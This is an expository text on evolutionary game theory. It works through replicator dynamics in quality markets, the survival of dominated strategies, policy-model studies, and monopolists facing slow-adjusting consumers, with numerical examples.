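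The equation behaves differently when buyers and sellers are separate populations, as in Friedman's used-car market. In a similar example with round numbers, firms sell either high- or low-quality products, and consumers either inspect before buying or do not. Inspection costs 1 and lets a consumer refuse a low-quality product.

| | Consumer inspects | Consumer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sells high quality | Firm 3, consumer 3 | Firm 3, consumer 4 |
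| Firm sells low quality | Firm 0, consumer −1 | Firm 5, consumer −2 |

Let x be the share of firms selling high quality and y the share of consumers who inspect. High quality earns 3 and low quality earns 5(1 − y), a difference of 5y − 2. Inspecting pays 4x − 1 and not inspecting pays 6x − 2, a difference of 1 − 2x. With two strategies in a population, the replicator equation reduces to the share, times one minus the share, times the difference in payoffs:

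x′ = x(1 − x)(5y − 2)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

The only Nash equilibrium is x = 0.5 and y = 0.4, where both differences are zero. If the market starts with half the firms selling high quality and 20% of consumers inspecting, it passes through four turning points and returns to where it began.

| High-quality share | Inspecting share | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | Low quality earns 4 against 3, so quality falls |
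| 0.18 | 0.40 | Inspecting loses consumers 0.3 on average, not inspecting 0.9, so inspection spreads |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | Low quality earns 1.9 against 3, so quality recovers |
| 0.82 | 0.40 | Inspecting pays 2.3 against 2.9, so inspection declines |

To see that the path closes exactly, divide the first equation by the second and put x on one side and y on the other:

(1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) dx = (5y − 2)/(y(1 − y)) dy

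Integrating both sides shows that x(1 − x)y²(1 − y)³ stays constant along each path. It equals 0.00512 on the path in the table and reaches its maximum, 0.00864, at the rest point (0.5, 0.4). The possible paths are loops around the rest point, like contour lines around a summit, and the market follows the same loop forever.

If u and v are small deviations of x and y from the rest point, then u′ ≈ 1.25v and v′ ≈ −0.48u. Combining these gives u″ ≈ −0.6u, so small cycles repeat about every 2π/√0.6 ≈ 8.1 units of time. Cycles that pass near the corners last much longer, because shares change slowly when they are close to 0 or 1. The length of a unit depends on how often firms and consumers revise their strategies, which can be determined only by observation, not from the model.

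The rest point is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable. Over a complete cycle, however, the average shares equal their rest-point values, 0.5 for x and 0.4 for y. The growth rate of x/(1 − x) is 5y − 2, and since x returns to its starting value, this rate must average zero, so y must average 0.4. The same argument applied to y gives an average of 0.5 for x. Average payoffs over a cycle also equal those in equilibrium, 3 for firms and 1 for consumers. Circling therefore doesn't lower either population's average payoff, although a firm or consumer who could predict the cycle could do better than the rest.

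In the café market the shares settled because crowding corrected any deviation. Here they do not settle, because a firm's profit depends on what consumers do and not on how many other firms sell high quality. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) turns this observation into a proof that covers any number of strategies in two populations. For the quality market, let U = ln(x/(1 − x)) and V = ln(y/(1 − y)). Then U′ = 5y − 2 depends only on V, and V′ = 1 − 2x depends only on U. If U is plotted horizontally and V vertically, all points at the same height move sideways at the same speed, and all points on the same vertical line move up or down at the same speed. A patch of starting points therefore changes shape but keeps its area. An asymptotically stable state would have to draw a whole patch into a single point, which is impossible if the area stays the same.

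A mixed state between two separate populations can never be asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. Only a strict Nash equilibrium can be, and in that state all firms use the same strategy and all consumers use the same strategy. With three strategies in each population, even permanent cycling is unusual. Hofbauer found that strategy shares generally drift away from a mixed state, but so slowly that the drift is noticeable only in long simulations.

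The cycle in the quality market also depends on the payoffs. If inspection cost 3 instead of 1, inspecting would pay 4x − 3 and not inspecting would pay 6x − 2, which is higher at every value of x. Inspection would therefore be strictly dominated and would die out. Once fewer than 40% of consumers inspected, low quality would earn more than high quality and would take over the market. Rational players would reach the same result only if firms worked out that no sensible consumer would inspect. Under the replicator equation, firms don't need to work this out, because the decline of inspection makes low quality more profitable and it spreads. In the end every consumer would buy low quality at a loss of 2, partly because the model leaves out the option of not buying.

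### Updating in steps

Firms may set quality once a season, and consumers may compare experiences once a month. If the shares using each strategy change in steps in both populations, each step follows the direction in which the market was moving when the step began. Because the market's path is curved, a straight step ends slightly outside it. The next step starts from there, so the cycles grow.

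With time steps of 0.1, a small cycle in the quality market widens by a little over a quarter each time round, and with steps of 0.01 by about 2.5%. Shorter steps therefore slow the spiral, but it stops only in continuous time. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that when both populations update in generations, the shares in such a market move away from the mixed state wherever else they start.

In a real industry with, say, 100 firms, an outward spiral can push the high-quality share below 1%. No firm then sells high quality, and imitation alone cannot bring it back. Consumers learn to inspect and refuse everything, so firms earn nothing, and each consumer still pays 1 to inspect.

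The outcome also depends on the order in which firms and consumers adjust. Hofbauer proposed a version in which they take turns, each responding to the other's latest shares. Like the continuous equation, this version preserves area, and its cycles do not spiral outwards. He warned against using standard differential equation software to study games between two populations, because it does not preserve the quantities that the equation conserves. A simulated market may therefore appear to move slowly towards or away from equilibrium only because of numerical error.

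Other small changes push the shares towards the mixed state. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in cyclic games with two strategies on each side, the mixed state becomes stable if each imitator observes two or more people instead of one. Hofbauer adds that a little random switching is generally stabilising, as is anticipating what the other side will do. An endless cycle of exactly constant size is a borderline case, so it is unlikely to appear in a real market.

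### Dominated strategies that survive

The dominance theorem is also less robust than its short proof suggests. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors and updates the population in generations. The original strategies get 1 for a draw, 2.35 for a win and 0 for a loss. The fourth gets 1.1 against any of them. It is never the best reply, because one of the original strategies does better against any population.

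If the three original strategies have equal shares, each earns about 1.12, more than the fourth strategy's 1.1, so the fourth strategy shrinks. But in this game, the jumps between generations push the shares apart until nearly everyone uses one or two of the original strategies. The average payoff then lies between 1 and about 1.09, because the best reply is rare at that point and hardly raises the average. The fourth strategy now earns more than average and grows. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that it never dies out unless the other three start with exactly equal shares.

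The example depends on large steps. Adding 4 to every payoff makes the proportional change in each generation smaller without altering which strategy beats which. The shares of the other three strategies then spiral in to equal thirds, and the fourth strategy's share shrinks. The example also requires that only a mixture dominates the fourth strategy. When a single strategy dominates another, the dominated strategy's share falls relative to the other's in every generation, however large the steps.

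Dekel and Scotchmer gave a second example that still holds when the time steps get shorter. Some players always use a dominated strategy, while others choose the best reply to the previous period's population. The second group fails to drive out the first. Optimising against the recent past is a limited form of rationality, so it need not eliminate a dominated strategy.

Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, studied dynamics in which each strategy's growth rate depends on current payoffs. They found the exact condition under which a strategy dominated by a mixture must die out. Roughly, growth must rise with payoff at a constant or increasing rate. The replicator equation only just satisfies this condition, because its growth rate is linear in payoff. If extra payoff has a diminishing effect on growth, dominated strategies can survive in some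 games.

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that, for every dynamic that meets four mild requirements, there are games in which a dominated strategy survives, even when a single other strategy dominates it. Rates of change must vary continuously with payoffs and shares, and strategies with higher payoffs must tend to grow faster. The population may stay unchanged only at Nash equilibria, and an unused strategy that would be a best response must attract users. The result does not apply to the replicator equation, because imitators never take up unused strategies.

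The proof starts from a game in which the shares cycle forever, such as rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss. It then adds a "feeble twin", a copy of scissors with its payoff lowered by a small amount d. Suppose people revise by picking a strategy from a list, as a shopper might from a catalogue, and switch at a rate proportional to the gain. A rare strategy is then as easy to find as a popular one. When scissors is doing well, the twin does almost as well and attracts nearly as many new users. The cycle returns to scissors before the twin can disappear.

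Hofbauer and Sandholm's simulations of this rule, known as the Smith dynamic, show how large the twin's disadvantage, d, can be without eliminating it. The twin regularly reaches at least 10% of the population if d is no more than 0.31, and at least 1% if d is no more than 0.66. These are large disadvantages in a game whose payoffs range from −2 to 1. The twin also survived in a simulation where people used proportional imitation nine times out of ten and chose from the list the tenth time. This mixture is more realistic than pure imitation, since some consumers in any market presumably find products without copying anyone.

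*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that dominated strategies can survive even under pure imitation if the imitation rule favours rare or frequent strategies. For example, a consumer favours rare brands if she notes which brands her friends use and then compares them without counting how many friends use each.

In all the examples with a feeble twin, the shares never settle. If they did, payoffs would become constant, and even people following simple rules would move away from the inferior strategy. The theorem is therefore reliable for markets that settle down. In a market that keeps cycling, an inferior product or business practice could last indefinitely if people sometimes choose from a list.

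*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, October 2026) reverses the theorem by multiplying each payoff by the logarithm of the share of opponents using the corresponding action. In a prisoners' dilemma, suppose cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 and 1. If half the opponents cooperate, the ordinary payoffs are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and the logarithmic payoffs are about −2.1 and −4.2. Because logarithms of shares are negative, larger payoffs become larger penalties, and cooperation takes over the population.

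This does not contradict the proof, which applies to whatever quantity drives growth. After the change, defection scores lower in every state, so it is now the dominated strategy. Whether the logarithmic version is appropriate depends on whether it describes the agents being modelled. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues interpret it as the reasoning of an agent who treats each strategy as a hypothesis about the opponent and updates its probability as evidence accumulates. A coffee chain that expands by reinvesting its profits does not reason this way, so the ordinary payoffs are the right ones there. Cyclic games cycle under both versions, but the logarithmic version moves the rest point.

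### Simulated policy games

Replicator equations for two or three populations are now common in public policy research. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (2026) cites games about emergency supplies, low-carbon power grids and pollution control. *Governance of dietary microplastic exposure risk in marine ranching* models government, sea-farming firms and consumers as populations, and *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models regulators, AI companies and users.

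These studies usually give each population two strategies, write down the payoffs, derive an equation for how the share using each strategy changes, and look for asymptotically stable states. *Who pays for urban environment management* (2026) applies the usual test for two populations to the four corners, the states where everyone in each population uses the same strategy. The test uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each share's rate of change responds to a small change in each share. A state is asymptotically stable if the table's determinant is positive and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is negative.

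In the quality market, all four corners fail the test. At (0.5, 0.4) the determinant is 0.6 but the trace is zero, as it is at every mixed state in a model of this kind, because neither population's payoffs depend on its own share. Someone who looks only for asymptotically stable corners would find none in the quality market and could miss the cycle. The equations in *Who pays for urban environment management* also permit a fifth rest point, with both populations mixed, for some parameter values.

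*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* (2026) shows how researchers choose the payoffs. It models drug companies that either comply with safety rules or do not, regulators who either inspect or do not, and members of the public who either scrutinise companies or do not. With y as the share of inspecting regulators and z as the share of the public who scrutinise, the advantage of complying over not complying is:

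−(C + k³y) + y(S + α) + zγ

C is the basic cost of compliance, and k³y is a further cost that rises with inspection. S is a subsidy to companies that comply, α is a fine for those that do not, and γ is a penalty imposed by the public. γ has some basis in data, since it represents shareholder losses that Jarrell and Peltzman documented. The shape of the formula is an assumption, and nothing about drug regulation requires the public's penalty to rise linearly with the number of people paying attention.

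An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on the chosen payoffs. Let C be 2, and let k³, S and γ each be 1. With a fine of 3, the advantage of complying is 3y + z − 2, where y is the share of regulators who inspect and z is the share of people who watch. Compliance then spreads if inspecting and watching are together common enough. With a fine of 0.5, the advantage is 0.5y + z − 2, which is negative even if everyone inspects and everyone watches, so compliance is strictly dominated and dies out. A simulation with the lower fine would show ethical conduct collapsing, but the payoffs already imply the collapse, and the simulation would add only its speed.

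The formula also doesn't contain x, the share of firms that comply. If the same is true of the other two populations, the argument about the patch of dye extends to three dimensions, and no state with all three populations mixed can be asymptotically stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund confirm that this result holds for any number of populations. A policy model that predicts a stable mix of honest and dishonest firms facing a mix of active and passive inspectors must therefore include something beyond the standard equation. For example, a firm's profit from cheating might fall as more firms cheat, which would have the same effect as crowding in the café.

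Another difficulty is the assumption that each kind of player forms a population. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* assumes three infinitely large populations and argues that regulators face selection because their budgets and survival depend on successful oversight. But a country generally has one drug regulator, and the model doesn't represent inspectors' offices copying more successful rivals. If y were instead the probability that a single agency inspects, the equation would need a justification like the reinforcement model of Börgers and Sarin, in which one learner makes frequent, tiny adjustments, but regulation seldom changes that way.

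Mirzaee, Keyvandarian and Samarghandi (2026) base their payoffs more closely on a real market, Canadian rail freight, in *Designing an Adaptive Robust and Evolutionary-Game Framework for Minimum Shipment Quotas*. In 2013 and 2014 a record grain harvest competed with crude oil for space on trains, and the government then ordered the two largest railways to carry minimum quantities of grain. The model includes a regulator, suppliers of oil, corn, barley and oats, and a rail carrier. The regulator chooses among quotas that an earlier calculation found to perform well under uncertainty. Mirzaee and colleagues calculate that quotas raise social welfare from 65.0 million to 288.2 million Canadian dollars, at an enforcement cost of 4.8 million.

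The most useful finding concerns oat. When the carrier's transport costs fall, oat looks profitable to carry at the highest price its suppliers could offer, so the regulator sees no need for a quota. But once the suppliers have adapted, they offer nothing for transport, and the carrier leaves the oat behind. A regulator can use a model of this kind to discover a problem it had not thought of. The welfare figures are weaker evidence because they depend on the calibration and on the assumption that the regulator and the carrier adapt as large populations do.

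*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) models pairs of consumers who would both like to run an appliance at the same hour, though power is expensive when both do. Both would save money by taking turns. Each consumer either insists on the preferred hour every time or copies the other's last choice, starting either at that hour or at a different one. The result can depend heavily on how much weight consumers give to later rounds, which the model represents as a number between 0 and 1.

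Perera and colleagues ran the two-population equation from 1,000 random starting points. With a weight of 0.51, most runs ended with everyone insisting on the preferred hour. With a weight of 0.95, a larger proportion ended in turn-taking, but they regard weights close to 1 as far from most real situations. In a game like this, with several possible end states, the outcome also depends on the starting shares and on how fast the two populations revise their strategies relative to each other. Relative speed does not change which corners are asymptotically stable, but it can change which of them a market reaches. To forecast the outcome, a researcher would have to measure both the starting shares and the relative speed.

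## What is lost when agents cannot look ahead

Agents in the replicator model respond to each strategy's current payoff, which some economists find implausibly naive. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, defends the approach but writes that agents in these models are naive in two senses. They do not understand that their own behaviour can affect what their opponents do later, and they usually ignore the possibility that their opponents are adjusting too.

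### Two kinds of naivety

Suppose two coffee shops face each other across a street. Each earns 3 a week if both keep their prices up and 1 if both cut them, while a shop that cuts alone earns 5. An owner who ignores her influence on her rival cuts her price to earn 5 instead of 3. If her rival matches the cut a week later and neither goes back, she has earned 6 after two weeks, the same as if both had kept their prices up, and she earns 2 less in every later week.

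A farmer who plants coffee trees because beans are expensive this year may overlook the thousands of other farmers planting for the same reason. She is right to ignore her own effect on the world price, because she is planting only a few trees. But with so many farmers planting, the price will probably have fallen by the time the trees bear fruit.

Both mistakes differ from being slow or ill-informed. The farmer could know every current price and still misjudge the future one. Someone who reviews her phone contract once a year is slow, but she may forecast the coming year's prices carefully. Sandholm treats slowness and short-sightedness as separate assumptions, which he calls inertia and myopia. Theorists can drop one and keep the other, as Matsui and Matsuyama did in a model whose agents reconsider rarely but look ahead.

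Mailath adds that the agents do not look for patterns in the past. They act as if the world were stationary, although they should be able to infer from their own changes of behaviour that it is not. In the quality market, where firms choose high or low quality and consumers choose whether to inspect, both sides could repeat the same cycle a hundred times without anyone noticing.

Fudenberg and Levine, who have long promoted the theory of learning, make the same criticism of it in *Whither Game Theory?* (2016). One of their examples is Sutan and Willinger's laboratory market with five suppliers. If every supplier expects yesterday's price to continue, a low price leads them all to produce nothing, the price jumps to 100, they all produce so much that it falls again, and the cycle repeats. The participants instead settled fairly quickly at a price of about 65, the equilibrium for five suppliers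 who take account of their own market power. They were therefore not all simply expecting yesterday's price to continue, but this does not show that they looked ahead. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that suppliers who expect the average of the last two prices would also settle down, at about the speed seen in the laboratory.

Their other example is harder to explain with a simple rule. For decades, airlines had trained crews to comply with hijackers, because most hijackings ended peacefully. On 11 September 2001, passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by telephone that other hijackers had flown planes into buildings, and they attacked their own hijackers 29 minutes after the hijacking began. They could not have been copying a more successful group, because nobody had yet tried resisting that day. They worked out from second-hand reports what would happen if they did nothing. Fudenberg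 and Levine conclude that people are "smart and sophisticated in ways it is hard to model".

### Large numbers, small stakes and slow change

Defenders of the model answer that foresight often adds little. Their simplest argument is that one agent in a large population hardly affects the others. In a city with a thousand coffee shops, no rival responds to one owner's price cut, so she loses nothing by ignoring her own influence. Sandholm's theory is meant for populations of this kind, with many small and anonymous agents. Mailath accepts that in a small population, people would surely notice that they affect one another, and imitation would then be a poor strategy.

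A large population does not completely remove the problem. In *Learning from Personal Experience*, Ellison (1997) added one fully rational player to a large population whose members learn from their own past encounters. He found that the rational player sometimes has a reason to give up a present gain, because behaviour in such a population can spread by contagion. The first user of a messaging app, for example, might put up with an empty network because the friends she persuades will persuade others. The incentive to influence others is stronger when there are only a few players. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2022) considers players who work out how their opponents learn and then depart from their own learning rule to teach them.

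The farmer's mistake does not depend on the number of agents, so the defenses of myopia that apply to it are small stakes and slow change. Sandholm argues that inertia is natural when people take part in many markets and can give each only limited attention. Inertia also makes myopia more sensible, because a strategy that does well now will probably keep doing well if others change slowly.

How much a firm loses by ignoring future payoffs depends on how long its choice binds it. At one point in the quality market's cycle, 18% of firms sell high quality, 40% of consumers inspect, and both qualities earn 3. Inspection is spreading, so high quality earns more for the next half-cycle, which lasts about 4.3 units of time. A firm that looks only at present payoffs has no reason to prefer high quality. If it picks low quality and cannot change for the whole half-cycle, it earns about 9.8 in total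 instead of 12.8. If it can reconsider ten times in that period, the mistake lowers its total by only about 0.07, because the two payoffs are still nearly equal when it next decides. Myopia therefore matters more in a decision that is hard to reverse, such as planting a coffee farm, than in choosing a brand of coffee.

Mailath has two further replies. First, if the shares settle at a Nash equilibrium, the world is from then on as stationary as the agents assumed, so their mistakes matter only before that point. This doesn't help in a market that keeps cycling, or in one that somebody else keeps changing. Second, he thinks the complaint about naive agents is misplaced. Modellers choose very simple games because they can solve them, but real people face far more complicated ones, and the agents' limits make sense only relative to that complexity. This is a good defence of the equation as an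 aid to intuition, but a weaker one of its use to forecast prices or sales in a particular market.

### A monopolist that plans ahead

Hummel and McAfee (2018), in *Evolutionary Consumers Imply Monopolies Exit*, model myopic consumers facing a forward-looking monopolist that sells a service such as cable television, mobile phones or insurance. Consumers can subscribe or cancel at any time, and there are so many of them that no individual affects the price.

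Suppose first that the service is worth the same amount, v, to every consumer. A subscriber gains v − p, where p is the price, and everyone else gains nothing. If x is the share who subscribe, the average gain is (v − p)x, and the replicator equation becomes

x′ = λ(v − p)x(1 − x),

where λ sets how fast consumers react. The firm knows this equation. It pays a cost c for each subscriber, discounts future profit at a rate r, and chooses prices for all future dates to maximise its total discounted profit. The best plan follows in four steps.

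1. Profit at any moment is (p − c)x, which can be written as (v − c)x − (v − p)x.
2. The consumers' equation gives (v − p)x = x′/(λ(1 − x)). Substituting this removes the price, so profit depends only on the path of x.
3. Integrating by parts turns the discounted total into the discounted sum of (v − c)x + (r/λ) ln(1 − x), plus a constant that depends only on the starting share.
4. The firm does best by keeping this expression as large as possible at every moment. Its slope is v − c − r/(λ(1 − x)), which equals zero at the target share

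x* = 1 − r/(λ(v − c)).

With v = 10, c = 6, λ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the target is 1 − 0.05/0.4 = 0.875. A less patient firm, with r = 0.1, aims for 0.75. If the formula gives a negative number, the target is zero and the firm charges as much as it can until its customers have gone.

The formula compares a gain now with a loss later. If the firm charges slightly more than 10 for a short time, it collects the extra from every subscriber but loses some of them, and each lost subscriber would have brought in 4 a year. With 95% of consumers subscribing and r = 0.05, the firm loses only 0.4 in later profit for each extra unit of money it collects, so overcharging is profitable. At 87.5% the gain and the loss are equal. At 50% the loss is four times the gain, so the firm should cut its price instead.

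The firm moves to its target as fast as it can and then charges 10, the price at which nobody has a reason to join or leave. If it started from 50%, it would give the service away for about 1.9 years. If it started above the target, it would charge the highest price allowed until enough subscribers had left.

A monopolist facing consumers who always played a best response would charge just under 10 and sell to everyone. When consumers adjust slowly, the firm loses an eighth of the market. As economists would expect, its target share rises with its patience, its margin and the speed at which consumers react. Hummel and McAfee call this version seemingly attractive, then show that it depends on all consumers valuing the service equally.

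### Consumers with different valuations

The odds of subscribing are the share of a group that subscribes divided by the share that does not. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the odds changes at a rate λ(v − p) in a group that values the service at v and faces a price p. A second group values the service at a lower amount u but faces the same price, so the price cancels when the two groups are compared. Over a time t, the ratio of the first group's odds to the second's grows by a factor of e^(λ(v − u)t), whatever the firm charges.

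Suppose two groups value the service at 10 and 9, half of each group subscribes at the start, and λ is again 0.1. If the firm charges 9, the subscribing share stays at one half in the lower group and rises toward one in the higher group.

| Year | Share of the higher group subscribing | Percentage points lost per year if the price jumps to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 25 | 92.4% | 3.5 |
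| 50 | 99.3% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.002 |

After a century, subscribers in the higher group would hardly react to a price 50% above what the service is worth to them, because the factor 1 − x in the equation, the chance of meeting someone who does not subscribe, would be close to zero.

Hummel and McAfee prove that when valuations cover a continuous range, the share of consumers who buy tends to zero under the firm's own best plan. After a long enough time, if any group has a middling share of subscribers, almost everyone who values the service a little more subscribes and almost nobody who values it a little less does. This stays true, whatever the firm charges, for as long as the firm cares about. At a discount rate of 5%, for example, profits more than about 92 years ahead make up only 1% of the value of a steady income. If prices hardly affect sales over such a period, the firm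 should charge close to the highest price allowed, which by assumption exceeds everyone's valuation. But at that price the share of subscribers falls in every group, so no fixed part of the market can keep subscribing forever.

In the first model, where everyone values the service at exactly 10, the firm keeps 87.5% of the market for good, but if valuations are spread evenly between 9.99 and 10.01, it eventually sells to nobody. If consumers fall into a limited number of groups with different valuations, and the ceiling on prices is high enough, the firm ends up selling only to the group with the highest valuation.

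The theorem also holds for some rules other than the replicator equation. Reactions need not be proportional to the gap between value and price, and subscribing can become faster or slower as the service spreads, provided that the rate of change falls to zero as a group's share nears 0 or 1. Hummel and McAfee argue that the theorem still holds if the service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and if the customers are firms, so they doubt the equation as a model of business buyers too.

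The firm exits slowly. In the calculations, λ is 1, cost is zero, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and just over 99% of consumers subscribe at the start. A patient firm with a discount rate of 2% still has 10% of the market after 450 years. An impatient firm with a rate of 20% falls below 10% after 45 years.

Their equation for the best price path implies that, in these cases, the firm's share after t years is approximately 1/(1 + rt). This doesn't depend on the speed λ, so the share would be almost the same if consumers reacted ten times as fast. The firm would still wait for each group to fill up and then raise the price. By year 50 the patient firm sells to half the market, the same share as a textbook monopolist with these consumers, but it charges about 0.75 instead of 0.5. Half of its customers then pay more than the service is worth to them. By year 450 the price is about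 0.99 and nine in ten of the remaining customers overpay.

### Foresight or faster reactions?

Consumers in this story do not need to forecast anything, because they can cancel at any moment without cost and no single consumer influences the price. Someone who subscribed whenever the price was below her valuation, and cancelled whenever it was above, would do as well as someone who knew every future price. The consumers overpay because they react too slowly to the current price.

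Hummel and McAfee confirm this with a second theorem. They change the equation so that the speed of change no longer falls toward zero as shares approach 0 or 1, but leave the consumers otherwise unchanged and still myopic. As long as some consumers value the product at more than it costs to make, sales no longer tend to zero. If sales did, the firm could earn more than by staying out of the market, because a price between its cost and those consumers' valuation would quickly win customers back.

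In the earlier example, if the service is worth 10 to everyone, the firm charges 8, and only one consumer in 10,000 subscribes at first, the share of subscribers takes about 35 years to reach 10% under the replicator equation. It would take two years if the factor x(1 − x) always had its largest value, 0.25. Change is also faster under the Smith dynamic, in which people choose from a list. Its consumers are just as myopic, but when the price is 15 and nearly all of them subscribe, they leave at a rate of about 50% a year, compared with 0.33% under the replicator equation.

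So the exit is stronger evidence against the assumption that consumers change their minds only by imitation than it is against myopia. Hummel and McAfee attribute the slow adjustment to imitation, since under the equation people reconsider only after meeting someone who has made the opposite choice. They find this plausible for insurance, and for cable television or mobile phones, whose users may not realise they would be happier without the service until they meet someone who has given it up.

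Even consumers who only imitate others learn unusually little from the people they meet in this model. Each group follows its own equation, so subscribers in effect compare themselves only with people who value the service exactly as they do. If they met people from the whole market, then once the firm had lost half its market, half the people overcharged customers met would be non-subscribers. Overcharged customers would then leave much faster, and overcharging them would be less profitable.

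Hummel and McAfee suggest anticipation as one of several remedies. A consumer who expects an overcharge to continue may leave sooner than one who responds only to its present size. This makes most sense when cancelling takes some trouble, though their model assumes it takes none. A subscriber might tolerate one expensive month but not a year of them. Memory could have the same effect, because people can notice a persistent overcharge without forecasting. Hummel and McAfee also mention best-response models for markets in which nearly everyone has already adopted the same strategy. Later theorists have written equations that include anticipation, and consumer studies test directly whether people look ahead.

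Hummel and McAfee reject the replicator equation as a long-run model of consumers, but they allow that it may be a reasonable approximation in a short empirical study, because the exit takes so long. They also consider it plausible where no strategy is likely to die out. Such a study seems safest when shares stay between 10% and 90%. In that range the equation's factor x(1 − x) varies only from 0.09 to 0.25, so its paths are fairly similar to those of an equation with a constant reaction speed. At a share of 99.9%, the factor is 0.001, and the effects of a price rise under the two equations can differ by a factor of 250.

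## Models that add forward-looking agents

Some models let agents extend present trends a little into the future, and others let them forecast the whole path of the market. A third group treats forecasting as a strategy that costs money and competes with cheaper rules. Depending on the kind of foresight, a market may stop cycling, leave a good equilibrium or fluctuate forever.

### Extending the trend

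The quality market cycles endlessly when firms and consumers react only to present payoffs. Selten (1991), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games*, studied two large populations that adjust their strategies to each other. In a preliminary version of the model, people adjust to what the other population did in the last period, and mixed equilibria are not stable. In the anticipatory version, they predict how the other population will adjust and respond to that. If they adjust in small enough steps, the mixed equilibrium becomes stable in every game with two strategies on each side and no equilibrium in pure strategies, including the quality market.

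To add anticipation to the quality market, replace each share that enters a payoff by the share plus τ times its rate of change. The number τ measures how far ahead people extend the trend. With x as the share of firms selling high quality and y as the share of consumers who inspect, the equations become:

x′ = x(1 − x)(5(y + τy′) − 2)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − 2(x + τx′))

When τ is 0.5, about a sixteenth of a small cycle, firms expect 47% of consumers to inspect at the point in the cycle where quality is lowest, although only 40% do. At 47%, low quality would earn 2.65 and high quality 3, so firms start moving to high quality before inspection reaches that level.

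Let u and v again be small deviations of x and y from the rest point (0.5, 0.4). The equations reduce to u′ = 1.25(v + τv′) and v′ = −0.48(u + τu′). Solving the pair for u′ and v′ gives the eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how small deviations develop:

(−0.6τ ± i√0.6)/(1 + 0.6τ²)

The real part of each eigenvalue is the rate at which deviations grow or shrink, and the imaginary part is the speed of circling. Without anticipation the eigenvalues are ±0.77i, so deviations circle at constant size. With τ at 0.5 the eigenvalues are about −0.26 ± 0.67i, so the market spirals inwards. One circuit takes about 9.3 units of time and shrinks a deviation to 9% of its original size. Even with τ at 0.1, a deviation shrinks by almost 40% per circuit. Anticipation doesn't move the rest point, because there is no trend there to extrapolate.

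These equations assume that both sides know the actual trend, including the effect of each other's anticipation. Selten's agents ignore that effect and expect the other side to react only to the present. With that assumption, the same calculation gives eigenvalues of −0.30 ± 0.77i, also an inward spiral. Selten found that when every strategy is in use, taking the other side's anticipation into account never changes whether an equilibrium is stable.

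His agents do need to know both sides' payoffs, which few firms know about their customers. Arslan and Shamma proposed a version in 2006 that needs only a person's own payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, write it as the ordinary replicator equation with each payoff π replaced by

π + γλ(π − z), where z′ = λ(π − z).

Here z is a running record of the payoff that lags behind the true value, and λ sets how quickly z catches up. When the payoff is rising, it is higher than z. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) explains that λ(π − z) approximates the payoff's rate of change, so the whole expression approximates the payoff a time γ ahead. In one version with separate periods, a person adds the last change in payoff to the present payoff. If a brand gave 3 last month and 3.4 this month, she acts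 as if it gave 3.8. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) traces the idea to control engineering, where designers steady a machine by making it react to where a signal is heading.

Toonsi and Shamma proved that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every strategy is in use, subject to a mild technical condition, some extended replicator equation converges to that equilibrium when it starts nearby. The same equation also works for games with slightly different payoffs. They also showed that no single extension works for all games, by constructing pairs of games in which any rule that settles at the mixed equilibrium of one fails to settle at that of the other. Some equilibria also require a rule whose internal memory is unstable, so a person using it might not settle on the best option even if payoffs stopped changing. Such rules are useful in engineering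 but implausible as descriptions of how shoppers behave.

Trend-following also leaves tipping points unstable. Suppose again that two messaging apps each give a payoff equal to their share of users. If one app is slightly ahead of an even split, its lead grows at a rate of 0.5 under the ordinary equation, and at 0.67 if people extend the trend by half a unit of time, because they join the app they expect to win. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, proved that no extension of the equation in a broad class with stable memory can make this kind of equilibrium stable. They also found a three-strategy game in which the shares settle at equal thirds under the ordinary equation, but move away if people also respond to a heavily smoothed record of past payoffs.

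### Forecasting the whole path

Someone choosing between messaging apps may care less about this month's trend than about which app people will use next year. Matsui and Matsuyama modelled such agents in 1995. Each agent gets a chance to change strategy only occasionally, at random moments. She correctly forecasts how everyone else will choose, and at each chance picks the strategy with the higher expected payoff until her next one, giving later payoffs less weight.

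Suppose shops trade in pairs and use either a shared ordering system, A, or a stand-alone system, B. A shop using A earns 4 if its partner also uses A and 0 otherwise, while a shop using B always earns 3. If x is the share of shops using A, those shops earn 4x on average. Under the replicator equation, x′ = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), so A spreads to all shops if its share starts above three quarters and disappears if its share starts below. If everyone uses A and a few shops switch to B, the share using A returns to 1.

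When agents are forward-looking, the population can leave A even if everyone uses it. Time is measured in units of the average wait between chances to change strategy, and r is the discount rate.

1. Suppose every shop expects all shops that get a chance from now on to choose B. The share using A after a time s is then e^(−s).
2. A shop choosing now is still bound by its choice after a time s with probability e^(−s), and it discounts payoffs at that date by e^(−rs).
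3. Weighted in this way, the average share of A while the choice lasts is (1 + r)/(2 + r).
4. With r at 0.1, this is 0.52. A is therefore worth 4 × 0.52 = 2.1, less than the 3 from B.

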